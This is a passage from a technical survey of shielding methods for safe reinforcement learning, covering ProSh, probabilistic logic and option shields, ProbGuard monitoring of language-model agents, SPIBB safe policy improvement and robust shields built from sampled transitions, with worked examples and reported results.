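The shield prevented between 43% and 63% of the violations but also reduced the reward. On the easier course, the point robot still had almost one violation per 100 steps of training. The simple penalty also became unstable in runs ten times as long, while two more elaborate versions remained stable.

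### ProSh: a learned estimate of the lowest cost

A program can also learn the risk of each action directly, without a simulator. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does this for constrained MDPs with discounted costs, using a critic that estimates the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve after a given action. As in the earlier risk-budget shield, the agent carries a budget. It assigns part of it to each action it might take, and the shield raises any amount below the critic's estimate. If the average is then too high, the shield mixes in the action that looks safest, with just enough probability to bring the average back to the limit.

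In the earlier example, the short route has a crash probability of 0.1 and the long route has no risk. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the agent always proposes the short route. If the critic estimates the short route's risk correctly, the shield sends the agent on the long route half the time. But if the critic estimates that risk as 0.06, the shield allows the short route with probability 0.83, and the true risk is 0.083.

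The safety theorem limits the damage from such errors. Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ the discount factor for costs. If the starting budget covers the estimated minimal cost, then

expected cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the excess can be 200 times the error Δ, because errors accumulate over about 100 steps. To keep a crash risk of 0.05 from rising above 0.06, Δ must be at most 0.00005. In a task with a cost limit of 10, an error of 0.05 raises the guaranteed limit to 20.

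The safety theorem also covers random environments, but the proof that the shield still allows a near-optimal policy applies only to deterministic ones. The earlier shield let the agent choose a separate budget for every possible next state, which requires knowing what those states are. ProSh gives each next state its estimated minimal cost plus an equal share of the remaining budget. The drone from the earlier example would therefore get the same budget in a tailwind as in a headwind, and lose as much reward as with CC-POMCP. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning where risk is most worthwhile.

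They also list cases in which the critic's error should shrink to zero, such as tabular Q-learning with enough exploration. These are mostly results about convergence in the limit, so a designer cannot use them to tell how accurate a particular critic is after a million steps. The designer can start with a smaller budget to allow for errors, but has to guess how much smaller.

ProSh was tested on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs each and cost limits of 5 or 10. The cost stayed below the limit throughout training on two speed-limited running tasks, and after a short initial period on two circling tasks. On the two navigation tasks, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. Of the other methods tested, only PPO-Saute was reliably safe on the navigation tasks, and it collected almost no reward. A cost limit of 10 permits some violations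 in every run, so staying below it does not mean avoiding them all.

### Shields written as probabilistic rules

Sometimes a designer knows what is dangerous in the next moment, even without a model of the whole environment. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, write this knowledge as a short logic program. Neural networks estimate the probabilities of uncertain facts, such as a 0.8 probability that there is an obstacle ahead. If accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

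The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose a car accelerates or brakes with probability 0.5 each, accelerating is safe with probability 0.28, and braking is always safe. The products are 0.14 and 0.5, so the shielded car accelerates with probability 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22. Its crash risk falls from 0.36 to 0.16.

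Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original, as measured by the rules, but they set no limit on its risk. If the car originally accelerates 99% of the time, the shielded car still does so 97% of the time and has a crash risk of about 0.69. Training adds a separate penalty for unsafe policies to reduce this risk. They also prove that learning converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect. Shields that only reject actions can prevent convergence, because the learning algorithm updates a different policy from the one that acts.

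The tests used a star-collecting game, a version of Pac-Man and a racing game, with sensors more than 99% accurate. With these sensors, the method had 51% fewer violations than an unshielded agent and 25% fewer than one whose shield treated every action as either safe or unsafe. In the racing game, that stricter shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's momentum.

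Looking further ahead helps but soon takes much more computation time. In Pac-Man, extending the rules from one step to three reduced violations by about 30%. One evaluation took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four.

### Judging several steps at once

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this growth by learning the safety of whole manoeuvres. An option is a fixed way of acting for several steps, such as driving left to the next intersection. Its safety is the probability that every step in it is safe. A critic learns this from experience with the rule

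safety now = safety of this step × (1 if the option ends, otherwise safety of the rest)

averaged over what may happen next. If three steps remain and each is safe with probability 0.99, the option's safety is 0.99³, or about 0.97. The shield then reweights options just as the earlier shield reweights single actions.

If every option ends within N steps, applying the exact rule N times gives the unique correct answer. But the exact rule requires the transition probabilities, and the theorem does not bound the error of a critic that learns from samples. Ascari and colleagues also assume that the safety rules are correct, the sensors have no noise, and suitable options are already defined.

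They tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city, with 10 runs per setting. On a map of 43 by 43 cells, the agent had to take a long detour around pedestrians and a military zone during school hours. With a critic trained beforehand, the agent committed almost no violations while learning the task. With a critic trained alongside the agent, it committed 83% fewer violations than a penalty method that also used options. The one-step logic shield also led to few violations, but the agent trained with it never learned to reach the goal.

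On a smaller map of 23 by 23 cells, the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3, whatever it chose. The option shield had 98% fewer violations than the one-step shield when its critic was pretrained, and 75% fewer when the critic learned during training. Part of the difference could arise because the one-step rules always treat stopping as safe, although an agent that tries to stop may slide into a pedestrian. Collecting the pretraining data may also involve violations. Even the larger map has fewer than 4,000 combinations of position and school hours, so a model checker could easily handle both maps if the probabilities were known.

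### Predicting the behaviour of language-model agents

Agents that run on large language models have no convenient list of states either. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, fits a small model to recordings of an agent's behaviour. A designer chooses a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of these facts is a state. The program counts how often one state follows another and turns the counts into a Markov chain, which is an MDP with a fixed policy. In a household example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps from one state, or about 17%.

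While the agent runs, the model checker PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this probability is below the required level, for example 0.86 when 0.9 is required, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt that states the rule and the predicted danger. The agent can ignore this warning, so ProbGuard is not a shield in this mode. A stricter mode stops the agent instead.

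In household tasks, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its unmonitored level. The strictest stopping mode reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues also tested the system on Apollo, self-driving software that does not use a language model. In seven scenarios, the system predicted every violation. At the setting that produced no false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, so the shortest came too late to be useful.

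The method has a PAC guarantee. Once every state has enough visits, the computed probability is within ε of the true value with confidence 1 − κ, and the program can stop collecting data. The number of visits required grows with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in the transitions affect the final probability. In the driving tests, this factor was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, which multiplies the number of visits by at least 10¹⁴. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs per scenario and say that this is far too few for the guarantee.

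The few chosen facts must also capture everything relevant about the past. If the stove becomes dangerous after ten minutes but the state does not include how long it has been on, the chain gives the same risk after one minute as after nine. The recordings were made before deployment, so a new language model or a different mix of tasks can make the probabilities wrong.

### Which assumptions can a user check?

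| Method | What must be true | Possible check before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate model-based shielding | Small one-step error in every state | Only in states where test data exist |
| ProSh | Small critic error for every state and action | Only for selected states, by running the backup policy |
| Probabilistic logic shield | Correct rules and sensor probabilities | Experts can review the rules and test the sensors |
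| Option shield | The same, plus an accurate critic | Rules and sensors as above, critic only by sampling |
| ProbGuard | Enough data, suitable facts, unchanged behaviour | The program can check the amount of data from its counts |

Logic shields have the easiest assumptions to check but give the weakest guarantees, because reweighting does not keep risk below a chosen threshold. ProbGuard's rule for the amount of data is the only condition here that a program can check, and the driving tests did not meet it.

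The world model's assumption is especially hard to test. If the model omits a danger that occurs with probability 0.0015, a user needs about 2,000 trials from the same state to see it at least once with 95% confidence, but an agent that learns from images may never see exactly the same state twice.

A user can avoid all of these assumptions by freezing the trained agent and its shield and testing them together. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, the risk of failure per run is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and the agent stays frozen. Testing the finished agent also provides no protection during training, when the shielded Atari agents broke their rules tens of thousands of times.

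## Shields built from sampled transitions, 2023 to 2026

Estimates from a table of counted transitions have a proven bound on their error, unlike the predictions of a neural network. The counts can come from a simulator, the agent's own training or records of a policy already in use. Learning only from fixed records is called offline reinforcement learning. The weakest guarantee it can offer is that the new policy will be no worse than the one that produced the data.

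### No worse than the old policy

Safe policy improvement gives a PAC guarantee that, with confidence 1 − κ, the new policy's expected reward is at most ε below that of the old policy, known as the baseline. The standard method is SPIBB, which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). It changes the baseline only where there is enough data, so an action that appears fewer than n times in a state keeps its baseline probability there. The remaining probability goes to the action with enough data that has the highest estimated value. The algorithm then recomputes the values and repeats this step until the policy stops changing.

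*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) illustrates one such step for a state with four actions.

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough data? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate is based on too little data, so its probability stays at 0.2. In a variant that may lower but not raise the probability of rare actions, action 1's probability of 0.1 also moves to action 3.

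On randomly generated MDPs, Laroche and colleagues found that some other methods earned about as much reward on average as the SPIBB methods. However, only the SPIBB methods avoided falling unacceptably far below the baseline in the worst 1% of runs. The SPIBB methods were too cautious when data sets were small.

The proof requires far more data than anyone uses in practice. *More for Less* (2023) gives the standard requirement as

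n = 32 · G² · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / κ) / (ε² · (1 − γ)²)

where G is the largest possible total reward, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The factor 2^S counts all possible sets of next states. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions, G = 1, γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, the program may change an action's probability only after seeing it about 33 million times in that state. With a more typical n of 20, the formula gives an ε of 128, although no policy can lose more than 1.

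*More for Less* derives tighter bounds, and in a grid world its best method needed about half as much data to start improving on the baseline. However, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues concluded in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) that the guarantees help only with huge amounts of data.

### SPIBB with tree search

SPIBB computes a policy for every state, and its running time grows with the square or cube of the number of states. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rule only in the states that the agent visits. Its algorithm, MCTS-SPIBB, simulates futures with transition probabilities estimated from the data. At each state in the search tree, it takes each rarely observed action with the baseline policy's probability, and otherwise uses UCT to choose among the well-observed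 actions. The agent then chooses its real action by applying the SPIBB rule to the values from the search.

Castellini and colleagues prove that this policy converges to SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows. Their proof builds on the 2006 convergence theorem for UCT, so it has the same gap.

The program was tested on a ring of computers that fail at random, where the agent can restart one machine at a time. Each extra machine doubles the number of states. The data consisted of 5,000 runs with n = 5.

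| Machines | States | Actions with enough data | Methods that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 98% | all |
| 10 | 1,024 | 18% | all |
| 12 | 4,096 | 12% | SPIBB with dynamic programming, tree search |
| 20 | 1 million | 6.1% | tree search |
| 35 | 34 billion | 4% | tree search |

With 4,000 simulations, tree search took about 12 seconds per step and still improved on the baseline with 35 machines. The 4% must refer to states that occur in the data or during a run, because 5,000 runs cannot cover 4% of more than a trillion state-action pairs. In every other state, all actions are rare and the agent follows the baseline. The search therefore scales to very large models, but it improves less on the baseline as the data become sparser. Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues later described another scalable version, based on dynamic programming, in *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*.

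### Why this does not limit risk

A policy can satisfy the improvement guarantee and still be dangerous. In the earlier example, the short route earns 10 with a crash probability of 0.1, and the long route earns 6 without risk. A baseline that takes the short route on one trip in five earns 6.8, with a risk of 0.02. Given enough data, SPIBB correctly estimates that the short route earns more and returns a policy that always takes it. This raises the reward to 10 and the risk to 0.1, twice the threshold ν of 0.05.

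SPIBB can also preserve dangerous behavior from the baseline. If the baseline takes a dangerous action with probability 0.01 in a state it has visited 200 times, the action appears about twice in the data. That is too rare for SPIBB to change, so the new policy will keep taking the action. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also criticize SPIBB for assuming that the baseline is safe and guaranteeing nothing about the actual risk.

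### A shield that is safe for every plausible model

The risk-budget shield does keep risk below ν, but it needs the true transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues adapted it in June 2026 to probabilities learned from samples. The new shield works as follows:

1. Sample every action in every state, and compute an interval for each transition probability so that all the intervals are correct at once with confidence 1 − κ.
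2. Compute an upper bound U(s) on the minimal risk by value iteration, using the worst probabilities P that the intervals allow:

   U(s) ← min over a of max over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) · U(s′)

3. If U(s₀) is at most ν, start the agent with a risk budget of ν. Otherwise the data are insufficient for a shield.
4. At each step, let the agent choose its action probabilities π(a) and a budget q(s′) of at least U(s′) for each next state. Accept the choice only if the average new budget stays within the current budget q, even in the worst case:

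   Σ π(a) · max over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q

Any policy the shield accepts has a risk of at most ν in every model that fits the intervals. With confidence 1 − κ, the true MDP is one of these models, so the limit also holds there from the first training episode. If U is exact, the shield also accepts every policy that is safe in all of these models. As with the earlier shield, this does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent declares its budgets in advance.

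A single state with two successors is enough to show the difference between an estimate and an interval. A truck can take a safe detour or cross an old bridge, ending up either on the far bank or in the river. The bridge fails with probability 0.08, but the program isn't given this number. The threshold ν is 0.05, and the bridge fails in 2 of 50 simulated crossings.

A shield that uses the point estimate sets the risk at 2/50 = 0.04 and lets the truck cross every time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.137, so the robust shield uses 0.137 and allows a crossing with probability 0.05/0.137, or about 0.36. The last row of the table is for 400 failures in 5,000 crossings.

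| Basis for the shield | Assumed failure probability | Permitted probability of crossing | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Point estimate, 50 crossings | 0.04 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Interval, 50 crossings | 0.137 | 0.36 | 0.029 |
| Interval, 5,000 crossings | 0.088 | 0.57 | 0.045 |

Two failures in 50 crossings is an ordinary sample. The point-estimate shield permits too much risk whenever the bridge fails three times or fewer, which happens in about 43% of samples of this size. The robust shield does so only if the bridge never fails, which happens in about 1.5% of samples.

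The robust shield may block a policy that is safe in reality because it is unsafe under some model in the set. Another theorem bounds the lost reward, but the bound is loose. Suppose γ is 0.9, every model in the set is within 0.001 of the truth, and the safest policy's worst-case risk is 0.05 below ν. Even if the computed minimal risks are exact, the bound allows a loss of about 40% of the largest possible difference in reward. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating even one probability to within 0.001 takes almost two million samples.

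### Results by number of samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on the six problems in the table, with 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state and an overall confidence of 95%.

| Problem | States in the shield's model | Permitted risk ν |
|---|---|---|
| Media player, limited use of fast mode | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media player, random danger level | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Grid with bombs | 225 | 0.5 |
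| Grid with bombs and medics | 4,950 | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | 4,624 | 0.05 |
| Pac-Man, slippery floor | 4,624 | 0.5 |

In the grid with medics, an agent that hits a bomb must reach a medic within 10 steps and stay there for another step. An automaton with 22 states tracks this rule, and pairing its states with the 225 grid states gives 4,950 combined states. The automaton is known, so the program needs to sample only the grid.

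With the fewest samples, the robust shield sometimes could not be built, for example in slippery Pac-Man, because no policy was safe for every model in the set. With somewhat more samples, the shielded agents were safer than required and earned less reward than they could have. As the number of samples grew towards 20,000, their reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. The point-estimate shield could be built from any amount of data, and agents using it often earned a high reward, but they frequently exceeded the permitted risk with small and moderate numbers of samples. If the program also had to discover which transitions exist, it needed a minimum number of samples before it could build a robust shield.

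The safety measurements are rough. Each of three training runs ended with 15 test episodes, and even 45 episodes without a failure are consistent with a risk of 6.4%, which is above Pac-Man's limit. The case for the robust shield's safety therefore depends on the proof. The proof allows a 5% chance that the intervals are wrong, so before sampling starts, the overall probability of a capture in Pac-Man can be almost 10%.

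The tested program also gave every next state an equal share of the spare budget, as ProSh does, whereas the theory lets the agent divide its budget. The equal split is still safe, but the theorem that the shield allows every safe policy no longer applies.

### Shielding a policy learned from records

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can sample any action in any state, whereas Galesloot and colleagues have only the records of a baseline policy, a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and the graph of possible transitions. Galesloot and colleagues' method, published in May 2026, builds an interval MDP from the records. For every action, it computes the worst-case probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state before reaching a target, or never reach a target, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible after that action. The shield allows the action if this probability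 is below a threshold.

The program then applies the shield to the baseline and divides the probability of each blocked action equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB improves this corrected baseline without bringing back any blocked action, so the original baseline no longer has to be safe.

With confidence 1 − κ, every allowed action leaves the agent some way to keep its remaining risk within the threshold. Like a δ-shield, this shield doesn't limit the total risk, because it doesn't account for risks already taken.

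The guarantee also assumes that every state has an action that meets the threshold. If a state has none, the shield allows the safest action and any others within a small margin of it. This probably happens often in the largest test, a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, 118,000 states and a threshold of 0.01. With a million transitions and κ = 0.1, Hoeffding's formula requires about 84,000 observations of an action in a state to estimate that action's transition probabilities to within 0.01.

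Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded methods on four problems, three of which had between 26 and 64 states, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. With small data sets, the shielded methods generally got higher rewards, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In Pac-Man, the shielded methods got higher rewards in their worst 1% of runs than the unshielded methods got on average. With enough data, both kinds got similar rewards.

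In Frozen Lake, with small data sets, shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal and earned almost no reward. Unshielded policies also missed the goal, and they took unsafe actions. In some problems, the shielded baseline became worse as the data set grew. The added data narrowed the intervals enough to show that more actions met the fixed threshold, so the shield stopped blocking some of the baseline's poor choices.

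Galesloot and colleagues used average reward to judge whether a policy was safe. Only unsafe states had negative rewards, so a negative average meant that the policy sometimes reached them. But a positive average does not show that the policy's risk was below the threshold.

### Updating the shield during training

Brorholt and colleagues studied an agent that knows which transitions are possible and learns their probabilities while it learns its task. It has no earlier records and no simulator that can start in any chosen state. In the default version of their method, published in August 2026, the program updates its intervals for these probabilities every 1,000 episodes and computes a new shield with PRISM. The shield allows an action if the worst-case risk over the next 100 steps can be kept to 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

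A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. At first the intervals are wide, so an untested action looks dangerous even if it is harmless. The shield blocks the action, so its interval never narrows. When Brorholt and colleagues allowed only shielded actions, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and on two of the five problems it missed better routes.

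The agent therefore ignores the shield at 5% of its steps, or about five times in a 100-step episode, and chooses at random from all actions. This removes any limit on risk during training, and the default intervals have no finite-data guarantee either. In most of the problems, training still caused about as many accidents as it did with a shield based on the true probabilities.

After training, average risk was below 5% on four of the five problems and 8.3% on the fifth, where an aircraft must avoid another whose altitude changes at random. There, the shield kept the agent on the first tolerable route the agent found, because that route had the narrowest intervals. A safer route may have existed, but wide intervals would have made it look riskier. Caution about unfamiliar actions can therefore make an agent less safe. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the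 aircraft's risk to 12.9%, possibly because the agent settled on a route even earlier.

The number of steps the shield looks ahead also mattered. The table gives average reward and risk after training for two problems. In the first, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. In the second, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well.

| Steps ahead | Two roads: reward | Two roads: risk | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: risk |
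|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Without a shield, the agent crashed into the gravity well in 99.2% of episodes, despite a penalty for crashing. With a shield based on the true probabilities, it earned a reward of 19.86 at a risk of 4.5%. With the default adaptive shield, the risk was similar, but the agent earned less than half the reward.

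### Who takes the risks?

Estimating a small crash probability to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 400 crashes, however small the probability is.

Showing only that a risk is below a limit takes less data. After 59 trials of an action without a crash, its risk is below 5% with 95% confidence. But nobody knows beforehand which actions will pass this test, and 59 trials of an action with a true risk of 20% cause about 12 crashes on average.

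The three shields differ in where these crashes happen. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have them happen in a simulator, which must then have the right probabilities. Galesloot and colleagues use records from a baseline policy that has already taken the risks, but these records contain nothing about actions the policy never tried. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take the risks itself. They suggest starting with an optimistic shield, which allows an action until there is evidence that it is dangerous, and making the shield stricter over time. Most of the accidents would then happen early in training.

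An untried action has a worst-case risk of 1, so a shield with a fixed risk limit for each action blocks it completely. A risk budget could allow occasional trials, though Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did not test this. With a budget of 0.05 and a risk-free alternative, an agent could try the action on one run in 20, much as the delivery robot in the earlier example tried new policies. Collecting 59 trials at that rate would take about 1,200 runs, but the agent could try the action more often as the interval narrowed.

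### How far the tables scale

All three methods estimate each transition probability separately. The largest model was Galesloot and colleagues' maze, with 118,000 states, compared with 4,950 for the robust shield and 2,000 for the adaptive one. MCTS-SPIBB handled a model with 34 billion states, but its guarantee covers reward, not risk.

Collecting samples can be a bigger obstacle than memory. Existing tools can solve interval MDPs with tens of millions of transitions. If each action has two possible successors, a model with 10 million transitions has 5 million state-action pairs, and sampling each pair 20,000 times takes 100 billion samples. Collecting them would take about 28 hours with a simulator that produces a million samples per second, and more than 3,000 years with a robot that takes one step per second.

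Here too, leaving out whatever does not affect safety makes the shield's model smaller. In the Pac-Man environment used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, leaving out the coins reduces the model from about 10¹² states to 4,624.

When everything affects safety, the remaining option is to share data between states. The task scheduler did this by learning 32 distributions for a system with 10³⁰ states. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar structure to extend MCTS-SPIBB to teams of agents. A robust shield could use this structure to learn its intervals from fewer samples, but computing U would still require a value for every state in the shield's model.
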